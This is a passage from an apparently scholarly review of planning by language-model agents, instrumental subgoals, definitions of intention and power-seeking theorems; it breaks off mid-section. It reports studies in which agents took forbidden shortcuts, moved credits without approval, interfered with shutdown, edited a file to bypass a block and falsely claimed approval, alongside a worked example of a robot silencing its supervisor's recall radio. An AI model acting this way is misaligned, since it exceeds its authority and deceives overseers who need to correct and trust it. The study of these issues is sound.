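Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best classical planner solved 31. It solved only 16 of the problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In block stacking, Gemini often used the quick general method of putting every block on the table first.

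Scrambling the names does not fully hide a domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains, including Sokoban, from their structure alone, and it may have remembered similar problems from its training. But this can't explain much of its score, because in the four domains it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with scrambled names, compared with 141 with the original names.

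Many of the models' plans were longer than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the lift problem. A single wrong step would have made such a plan invalid.

The models used far more computing power. A classical planner runs on one processor core and often needs only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory to run. Classical planners also remain far better at finding the shortest plan. And there is no guarantee that a language model's plan is valid or that the model will find a plan if one exists. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) raises this as an objection to using models as planners at all. It recommends having models write planning programs, which people can verify once and then run with little computing power.

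Seipp, who helped develop the benchmark, gave similar advice in a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026). There is some evidence that the approach works. On a leaderboard for the same eight domains, a simple classical planner using search heuristics written by GPT-5 solved 450 of 720 problems.

### Checking steps and seeing what is reachable

A score for whole plans does not show which part of planning a model does badly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,040 questions of eight kinds about planning problems. Some are about single steps, such as which facts hold after an action. Others are about all possible states, such as which facts can never become true or which conditions are landmarks.

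Huang and colleagues fitted statistical models to the answers to find out how many separate abilities would explain them. Two abilities gave the best balance of fit and simplicity, with the probability of a correct answer given by

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) · σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the language model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ turns any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability mainly concerns single steps, and the second concerns reachability and landmarks. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering did better on the first ability but hardly better on the second.

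When it wrote out its reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93% of questions about checking a given plan and 76% of those about the result of an action. It correctly answered 57% of questions about reachable states, 54% of those about landmarks and 7% of those about which actions can ever become possible.

Further tests suggest that the model's main difficulty is listing the states. When Huang and colleagues gave it complete information about which states were reachable, its score on those questions rose from 57% to 70%. When they asked it to write a program to list the states, the score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. Whenever the program's list was right, the answer was also right.

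These results do not contradict those of Corrêa and colleagues. Huang and colleagues tested only open models, none with a stated size above 27 billion parameters, and they caution that larger models may differ. A model can also solve many problems without listing what is reachable. For example, unstacking all the blocks first never leads to a dead end, so a model that does this doesn't have to check for one. In Sokoban, however, a model that checks only whether each push is allowed can easily make the puzzle unsolvable.

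### How errors compound

Long tasks require very high reliability at every step. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of achieving each of 100 subgoals. If failures are independent and the agent never repairs one, its chance of achieving all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of having achieved every subgoal so far falls below one half at the 69th. To have an even chance of achieving all 100, it would need a success rate of about 99.3% on each.

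Repairs change this picture. Suppose the agent can make one more attempt after a failure, again with a 99% chance of success, but only if it notices the failure and the failure is reversible:

| Share of failures that allow a second attempt | Success on each subgoal | Success on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 37% |
| half | 99.5% | 60% |
| nine in ten | 99.9% | 90% |
| all | 99.99% | 99% |

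Agents that replan can do better mainly because they check the actual state and plan from there, so they carry forward only the mistakes they can't undo. An agent with a fixed plan acts as if every earlier step had worked, so if it loses a key, every later step that needs the key fails. Checking the state also corrects errors in the agent's world model. Richens and colleagues note that these errors compound over a long plan, so longer sequences of subgoals require a more accurate model.

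The assumption that subgoals fail independently also matters. Suppose the office robot's gripper is broken on one day in a hundred and works perfectly otherwise. Each subgoal that needs the gripper still succeeds 99% of the time, but the robot completes all 100 on 99 days out of 100. When the gripper is broken, retrying does not help, and the robot needs a different plan, such as asking the porter. Linked failures can also make long tasks harder, if one mistake makes the next more likely.

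A model that reasons before acting can find and correct mistakes in a draft of its plan. If GPT-5 had written its 1,729-step plan without being able to correct errors, and those errors were independent, it would have needed a success rate of about 99.96% per step for an even chance of a valid plan. But that plan was the longest among hundreds of attempts, so it is poor evidence of how reliable the model usually is at that length.

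An agent that can replan will not necessarily do it well. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 tasks described in English. A hidden PDDL model determined which actions were possible. In one version, the language model had to write the whole plan in advance. In the other, it acted step by step and could inspect the current state at any time.

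Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent acting step by step can always do at least as well as one that plans in advance, provided it has enough turns, because it can ask for the task description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. In practice, the best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance, while no agent that acted step by step solved more than 40%. These step-by-step agents changed the state much more often than they inspected it, and most of their failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions did not hold. Adding a critic or a memory of past mistakes did not help.

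The test was strict in one respect, because a single impossible action ended the attempt. Agents could avoid such errors by checking the state first, but they could not recover from them. Every permitted action had exactly the predicted effect, so agents never had to replan after an unexpected outcome. The result shows that these agents often failed to check the state before acting, but it is weak evidence of how well they would recover when an action fails by chance. Some of the models were old, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

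Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts, whether they planned in advance or acted step by step. An agent that is committed in Cohen and Levesque's sense but rarely recognises an impossible goal will keep working on it until it makes a fatal mistake or runs out of turns.

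## How a planner adopts subgoals nobody specified

The office robot fetches the key because no plan can deliver the parcel without it. A planner that maximises expected value can also adopt subgoals it could succeed without, because they make success more likely.

### The radio calculation

Suppose the robot gains 100 points for delivering the parcel and loses 1 point for each action. There is a 10% chance that the supervisor calls the robot back before the delivery, and the robot always obeys a call it receives. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the robot loses a point for every action in its plan, even if a call cuts the plan short.

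| Plan | Chance of delivery | Actions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual six actions | 90% | 6 | 90 − 6 = 84 |
| Switch off the radio, then the usual six actions | 100% | 7 | 100 − 7 = 93 |

The robot therefore switches off its radio. No other action has "radio off" as a precondition, so the backward search that found the key would never produce this step. The planner finds it by comparing the expected values of whole plans.

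If the chance of a recall is *p*, switching off the radio gains 100*p* on average and loses 1, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. Counting only the actions the robot carries out makes little difference. If the call always came after the first action, the threshold would be 1.05%. The value of the goal matters much more. The threshold would be 0.1% if the delivery were worth 1,000, and 10% if it were worth 10.

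In the robot's model, a call is just an event that prevents a delivery, like a jammed lock. Nothing in this calculation refers to the robot's survival or the supervisor's authority. The same calculation could apply to a robot sent to water the plants, although whether most goals favour the same subgoals is a separate question.

### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that the robot can switch off the radio, that its model predicts this will block the call, that its objective assigns no value to the radio or to obeying, and that it chooses the plan with the highest value. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

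| Change | Usual plan | Radio off first | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | radio off |
| The robot cannot switch off the radio | 84 | not available | usual plan |
| The model omits the switch's effect on calls | 84 | 83 | usual plan |
| The model omits the calls | 94 | 93 | usual plan |
| The objective charges 10 for switching off the radio | 84 | 83 | usual plan |
| The planner accepts the first plan it finds worth at least 80 | 84 | 93 | either |

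Each change has a weakness as a remedy. Removing the switch does not help if another action has the same effect. If the robot can leave the radio in the hall with one extra action, that plan is also worth 93.

A robot without a world model can't predict what the switch does. It may still learn to use the switch if it has tried it often enough in training, because its average return is higher with the radio off.

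The penalty has to exceed 9 here, but that threshold depends on the chance of a recall. If the supervisor called on half of all days, switching off the radio would gain 49, and a penalty of 10 would no longer prevent it.

A planner that accepts any plan worth at least 80 may stop at the usual plan, or it may find the plan with the radio off first. If it requires at least 90, it can accept only the plan with the radio off.

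### Subgoals and side effects

Nobody asked the robot to knock over the files either, but this is a side effect, because the plan does not depend on it. If someone had bolted the files to the floor, the robot would take the same route, the plan would have the same value, and the robot would not spend any actions on making the files fall. If the radio switch were stuck, the plan would lose its advantage, and the robot would gain from silencing the radio in some other way as long as that took fewer than ten actions.

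The difference affects how strongly a planner's objective works against a correction. A penalty of just over 2 for knocking over the files makes the robot take the detour, since the direct route saves only two actions. For the radio, the penalty has to exceed 9, because the robot would give up a better chance of delivery.

The same event can be a side effect in one model and a subgoal in another. Suppose the robot's model predicts that the noise of the falling files will bring out the clerk, who will leave the office door open. The robot can then knock over the files, return to the hall and walk into the office without taking the key or unlocking the door, which saves two actions. The files fall as before, but knocking them over is now a subgoal because the plan depends on it.

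The robot's model may predict the fall with certainty in both cases, so foresight alone does not distinguish them. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a work on the logic of intention, starts from the principle that agents do not intend all the side effects they foresee. A definition of intention must therefore refer to the agent's reasons as well as its predictions.

### When an outcome is intended

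*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a definition of intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it.

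For the office robot, the plan with the radio off is worth 93. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Outcome | Alternative plan | Value without a guarantee | Value if the outcome is guaranteed | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio off | leave the switch alone | 84 | 94 | yes |
| Robot has the key | skip the trip to the mail room | −4 | 96 | yes |
| Files fallen | take the detour | 91 | 91 | no |

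The robot intends to have the radio off and to have the key, although neither is part of its final goal. It does not intend the files to fall. Ward and colleagues consider it essential that means count as intended. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed.

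The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂:

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π̂, with the outcomes *Y* fixed as they would be under π, in the settings *W*]

*U* is the agent's utility, the total value it receives, and a setting is one way all the chance events could turn out. The agent intends the outcomes in *Y* if the inequality holds and no smaller choice of *Y* and *W* would satisfy it. The last condition excludes side effects. Guaranteeing both "radio off" and "files fallen" would make leaving the switch alone as good as the robot's plan, but guaranteeing "radio off" alone would do the same, so the robot does not intend the files to fall.

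*Y* can contain several outcomes because one may not be enough to motivate an action. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not side effects such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

The settings have an odd consequence for the radio. The alternative's value rises to 94 even if the radio is guaranteed to be off only on the days when the supervisor calls. Under the full definition, the robot therefore intentionally causes the radio to be off on those days but not on the others, although it flips the switch every day. By contrast, in ordinary speech, a person who locks the door against burglars intends it to be locked every night.

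Because the definition uses the agent's own model of the world, it excludes some of the deviant causal chains that troubled Davidson. In one example, a man on his way to kill his uncle is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the man's model, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he does not intend to kill the pedestrian.

Legal definitions of intent are sometimes broader. Ward and colleagues note that "indirect intent" also covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from an intended result. A robot whose model predicted that the files would fall would intend the fall under this definition.

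*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses another legal test, under which an agent intends an effect if it would consider the action a failure without that effect. If the files had stayed in place, nothing would have failed. If the radio had stayed on, pressing the switch would have failed, but the delivery as a whole would probably still have succeeded. Whether the agent intended to turn off the radio therefore depends on whether the test applies to the single action or to the whole plan. The test is also hard to apply to an agent without a world model, because such an agent has no expectations about what its actions will do. The paper considers whether a policy shaped by past rewards could count as a kind of belief about what an action does, but says this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

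### Incentives to control a variable

A designer may want to know which subgoals a planner is likely to adopt before it has chosen a plan. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, approach this with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with separate kinds of node for the agent's decision, its utility and everything else. For the office robot, the relevant arrows are:

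- decision → radio → call received → parcel delivered → utility
- decision → files

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, under every optimal policy π\*, it matters how the decision affects *X*. Formally, there must be some decision *d* for which

E[*U* with *X* set as it would be under *d* | π\*] ≠ E[*U* | π\*]

Suppose the robot follows its best plan unchanged, but the radio behaves as if the robot had left the switch alone. The robot still incurs the penalty for seven actions, and calls now get through, so the value falls from 93 to 83. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the radio. If instead the files behave as they would have under the detour, the value remains 93, so the robot has no such incentive on the files.

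Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this kind of incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. A designer can check for such a path without knowing any probabilities or utility values. In one of their examples, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions.

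Ward and colleagues prove that their notion of intention requires the same path, but an agent can have an instrumental control incentive without the corresponding intention. This is because the incentive depends on what the agent would gain from controlling something, while intention depends on its reasons for what it does. Suppose the chance of a recall is only 0.5%. The usual plan is then worth 93.5 and the plan with the radio off is worth 93, so the robot leaves the radio on and does not intend it to be off. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the radio, because silencing it without penalty would raise the value to 94.

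A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the supervisor never calls, the path from the radio to the utility is still there, but the robot gains nothing from the switch. Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger. A designer who forgets an arrow, such as the one from the files to the clerk, will miss the incentive that depends on it.

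### Inferring intention from behaviour

An observer usually can't inspect an agent's model of the world or its utility, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test in which the observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. The observer could, for example, give the robot a radio with a dead battery. A robot that used the switch only to block calls would then stop using it. The test agrees with the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and abandons a policy only for a strictly better one.

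Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One agent, trained with the coin always at the right-hand end, ran to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin moved.

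In another experiment, GPT-4 had to make a user say "banana" and was told that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". By this test, getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental subgoal.

The test is informative only if the observer changes the outcome and nothing else. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence was supposed to fix one outcome, that the user has this knowledge. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed, the test, read literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the sentence also named the explosive in English, which may have made GPT-4 recognise the subject or give more weight to avoiding harm.

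### How often agents take forbidden shortcuts

The office calculation shows what a maximising planner would do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how real agents behave, using ten language models on seven simulated office tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service from being slowed down as its budget ran out. It could scale down services and request an extension, but it also had a tool for moving credits from another team, which required the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the agent could override a maintenance lock or interfere with the scheduled shutdown of its machine.

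Every task had eight variants, and each model attempted each variant three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the simulated system's state to determine whether the agent had taken the shortcut. The last column is calculated from the totals and differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Variant | Shortcut | What else was different | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
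| A | forbidden | nothing (baseline) | 4 |
| B | forbidden | the agent was monitored | 6 |
| C | covered only by vague rules | nothing | 14 |
| D | forbidden | the stakes were critical | 4 |
| E | forbidden | the stakes were critical and existential | 3 |
| F | permitted | nothing | 17 |
| G | permitted | the shortcut did not help with the task | 1 |
| H | forbidden | the official route was blocked | 37 |

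Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The program flagged 84 of these, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added two after examining them by hand. In one of the two added runs, the agent edited a file so that the blocked route would count as open. A later audit, done mainly by language models, found that three of the 86 were probably not shortcuts. For example, one of the program's rules seems to have misclassified a command that read a file as one that wrote to it.

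The total also includes 18 runs in which the rules permitted the shortcut. Agents took the shortcut in only 17 of the 840 runs (2.0%) where the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open.

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, and no other model took it in more than 6.5% of its runs. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. With so few tasks and models, the results are weak evidence of how different developers' models compare in general, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

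Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.9% to 17.6%. Permission raised it by 6.2 points and vague rules by 4.8. The rate was 7.6 points lower when the shortcut was permitted but useless than when it was permitted and useful.

These differences partly match the office calculation. Blocking the official route corresponds to making a recall certain, so that only the forbidden action leads to the goal, and a useless shortcut corresponds to a radio on which nobody ever calls. But the calculation also implies that a more valuable goal makes the shortcut more attractive, and describing the stakes as critical made no difference. Perhaps the description does not change how much an agent's choices favour the goal, or perhaps these agents were not weighing the goal against the rules as a maximiser would.

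In two runs of the budget task, the official measures left a shortfall of 500 credits. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from the other team and wrote that the finance department would settle the matter later.

The audit found that in 74 of the 83 confirmed cases the agent had tried the official route first. In 69 it had opened a document with the relevant rules before taking the shortcut, and in 78 it wrote something that linked the shortcut to the task. Some agents also gave false reports. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, said the finance department had approved one unauthorised transfer. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user's interests, and the typical agent improvised when the official route stalled.

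In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had produced the most cases, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the rules, a specific prohibition in the prompt and an approved way to report the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18.

The tasks were short and had no real users, and agents may behave differently if they recognise a test. In 11 of the 1,680 runs, an agent clearly wrote that it might be in a test. Only one of those 11 runs involved a shortcut, but agents may also recognise a test without writing that they do.

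Other tests produce very different rates, largely because they give agents different choices. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, at similar rates whether or not the action directly harmed safety or privacy. *ScopeBench* (2026) uses security exercises in which the goal always lies beyond a stated boundary. Agents crossed that boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. *ScopeBench* notes that these rates are an upper bound for situations in which a permitted route also exists.

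Agents also exceed their authorisation when a permitted route is available. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) presents 648 simulated tasks, each with a sufficient permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding the agent's authorisation, so the violations were usually avoidable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes safety tests in which agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations to complete their task.

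### Rival explanations

An agent may take a useful shortcut because its instructions were unclear rather than because the shortcut was useful. In 2025, researchers reported that some language models had resisted being shut down. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the objection by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda that the models may have resisted because their instructions conflicted, for example by telling them both to finish a task and to allow the shutdown. The vague rules in variant C of *Instrumental Choices* also raised the rate of shortcuts, which supports this explanation for some cases. The explanation fits the baseline and the blocked route less well, since the rules there forbade the shortcut.

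A planner may also adopt a subgoal out of habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on navigating grids with the full map in view. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The agent fetched the key it needed and reached the goal in all 100 of these runs.

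In a test similar to Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The way through was now always open, so an agent that pursued the key only to open the door would ignore it. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that were not on a shortest route to the goal, 75% went towards the key.

The agent may have collected some keys in passing, because it picked up a key automatically whenever it entered the key's square. Only about 3% of its moves were off the shortest route, so the 75% figure is based on a small number of moves. Arghal and colleagues do not report how many of those moves would have gone towards the key by chance.

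Another set of grids offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress this association when the key was useless.

If so, an agent can pursue something that looks like an instrumental subgoal without calculating that it will help. For example, a robot that had learned to switch off radios in offices where calls were common might keep doing so in an office where nobody ever called, whereas a planner with a correct model would stop.

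Habit explains less of the behaviour reported in *Instrumental Choices*. Agents took a permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped but in only 1 of 210 when it did not, so their behaviour depended strongly on whether the shortcut was useful. The agents were mostly much larger models, and their tasks had little in common with games. A learned association could still have contributed, for example if training often rewarded agents for finding a way around an obstacle.

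Training that rewards success does not always make such behaviour more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 test questions to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model. The questions invited behaviour such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted actions, and they used a second model to judge whether the answers contained it. The rate was 25.0% before training on preferences between answers and 38.2% after. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the rate rose to 46.1% and then fell to 11.8% in the final version. In a larger model of the same family, the rate was also lower at the end (22.4%) than before preference training (35.5%).

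This measures what a model writes about a scenario, not what it does with tools. The judgements are also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average and 55% at the peak. Still, the late fall is compatible with the office calculation. Reinforcement learning favours a subgoal only if it helps earn the reward, and evading shutdown does not help solve a mathematics problem.

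## Whether different goals lead to the same subgoals

The office robot would have had the same reason to switch off its radio if its job had been to water the plants. The instrumental convergence thesis is the general claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental subgoals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described several such "drives" in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. Bostrom claimed that some subgoals would help an agent achieve almost any goal in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

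The usual examples of subgoals that serve many different goals are staying in operation, keeping one's final goal unchanged, and acquiring resources, information and better reasoning. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) groups most of these under power, the ability to influence what happens. For example, a robot that is switched off can't fetch coffee or make paperclips, so a robot with either goal has a reason to stay on.

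Bostrom's formulation runs together claims that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates. If we also ask what a subgoal costs, there are four:

- The subgoal would make success more likely for most final goals.
- The subgoal is worth its cost for most final goals.
- Intelligent agents are likely to pursue it.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

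Showing that an agent would pursue a subgoal by any means takes more support than showing that the subgoal would be useful to it. Money would help almost anyone achieve their goals, but, as Thorstad points out, most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

### Four final outcomes

Suppose the office robot can either stay on and choose to be stationed permanently in the hall, the mail room or the office, or be switched off permanently. A modeller who knows nothing about the robot's goal draws a value for each of these four outcomes, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the best outcome requires staying on is therefore 3/4. If staying on left a hundred outcomes open, the probability would be 100/101,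 or about 99%.

This supports only the first claim, because it ignores how much the robot gains. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and staying on has a cost on the same scale. It is then worthwhile only if the best of the three working outcomes beats "off" by more than the cost:

| Cost of staying on | Probability that it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
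| 0.5 | 27% |

The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If being off in the hall, off in the mail room and off in the office count as three separate outcomes, the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2, although the robot and the building are the same.

### Resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that divides its resources among separate regions of the world. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how resources used at one step produce new resources at the next.

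Suppose an agent's goal concerns only the first region, but every unit of resources it uses in the second returns three units a step later. If it has time, the agent will exploit the second region first, because it will then have more to use in the first. An agent whose goal concerns only a third region would do the same. Neither has any reason to spare what the second region contains. This no longer holds if exploiting the second region uses more resources than it yields, or if the agent's goal gives enough value to leaving it alone.

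Tarsney objects that a result with such specific rules offers limited support for a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

### The symmetry argument

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general result for MDPs. They keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They compare each reward function with its rearrangements rather than assuming that some goals are more probable than others.

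Suppose the robot's four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 0, with "off" the best. Swapping the value of "off" with that of any other outcome makes staying on the better choice:

| | Off | Hall | Mail room | Office | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | off |
| Swap off and hall | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | stay on |
| Swap off and mail room | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | stay on |
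| Swap off and office | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | stay on |

There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes. Switching off is best in 6 of them and staying on is best in the other 18, which is again three-quarters.

The general proof compares two actions, *a* and *b*:

1. List everything the agent could do after each action, describing each course of action by how much time the agent would spend in each state, with later time discounted.
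2. Find a way of pairing up states such that swapping the members of each pair turns every option after *b* into an option after *a*. The options after *a* then contain a copy of the options after *b*.
3. Take any reward function for which *b* is better than *a*, and swap the rewards of the paired states.
4. The copy after *a* is now worth what the options after *b* were worth before. The options after *b* are now worth only what the copy was worth before, which was less. Action *a* is therefore now better.
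5. Two different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements favour *a* as favour *b*.

The theorem also requires that the agent cannot reach those states by any third action. By itself, it guarantees only that the count for *a* is at least as high as the count for *b*, not that it is three times as high.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

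Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest return the agent can get from *s*, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

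Models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. For agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, Turner and colleagues prove that most rearrangements of the rewards favour ending up somewhere other than any one such state. To end up elsewhere, an agent must never enter shutdown, though it may idle in the hall for a while because it can leave again. A completely short-sighted agent, with γ = 0, has no such tendency. It compares only the rewards of the two possible next states, and if the modeller draws those from the same distribution, "on" and "off" are equally likely to have the higher reward.

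Keeping options open can also be harmless or even welcome. The same theorem implies that most reward functions give an agent a reason not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would leave the agent fewer possible futures.

The result applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Even there, the more powerful state is not always the one that most agents prefer. A state can have high average value because it is extremely valuable under a few reward functions, while another state is slightly more valuable under most others. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

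### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes *A* to another set *B* if rearranging the setting can change its choice from *A* to *B*. If *n* rearrangements always do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*. In the four-outcome case *n* is 3, giving the three-to-one ratio.

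The condition covers every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This includes a planner that picks at random among all plans whose expected utility is above some threshold, so accepting a good-enough plan does not remove the tendency. The condition excludes a procedure that chooses *A* whatever its setting.

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better learners are more retargetable. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never found its way out of the first room, so no change in the rewards could make it leave. A learner that can explore three more rooms can finish with a key from the first room, a sword from another, or both. If its rewards keep it in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values makes it go for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that real-world agents will become retargetable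 in the same way, and so tend to seek power, once training can teach them the long sequences of actions that power-seeking requires.

The prediction depends on whether the settings assign values to outcomes or to moves. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down. If the settings assign values to outcomes, most of them favour climbing down. If they assign values directly to the five moves, four-fifths of them favour a move that kills the player. The theorem holds in both cases. To apply it to a real agent, we need to know that training shapes the agent's preferences over outcomes rather than over actions.

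### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad mainly objects that counting rearranged goals gives little evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have. Suppose Thorstad meets an old lady at a road crossing, and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. As with the robot, these values can be arranged in 24 ways, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. But Thorstad was never at serious risk of having any of those 18 sets of values, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not raise the risk much. A capable agent that learned its values from reasonable training data might likewise have had little chance of acquiring most of the rearranged goals.

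Turner and colleagues describe their result as what to expect of an arbitrary reward function when nothing else is known. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems do not show how hard this is, because they do not model training.

Thorstad's second objection supposes that switching off the robot sends it to Dreamland, a permanent simulation with nine possible final states, in each of which it counts sheep in a different way. Switching off now leads to nine of the twelve final outcomes, so it is the best choice for nine-twelfths of the rearrangements. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make most agents accept shutdown by adding enough dreams. If it is unsound because a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, then the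 number of outcomes on each side is not a good guide to what an agent would choose.

The second alternative is more plausible. The three stations are relevant to shutdown only if the robot's goal distinguishes between them. A goal about parcels or plants distinguishes between many states of the office, but not between the contents of different dreams. So the case for staying on needs a premise about what agents' goals concern, as well as the number of options.

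Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion that the argument about catastrophe needs. If a dangerous agent would resist shutdown, that explains why people might fail to stop it, but not why it would want to disempower humanity in the first place. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is useful for saving whales or benefiting humanity as well as for harming it.

### Power in decision trees

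Tarsney drops the assumption that rewards accumulate over time and uses decision trees instead. A tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome, and the agent chooses the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing the agent's utilities at random under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change the probability of the draw, no range of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. The results in the last column of the table hold for every distribution that meets these conditions.

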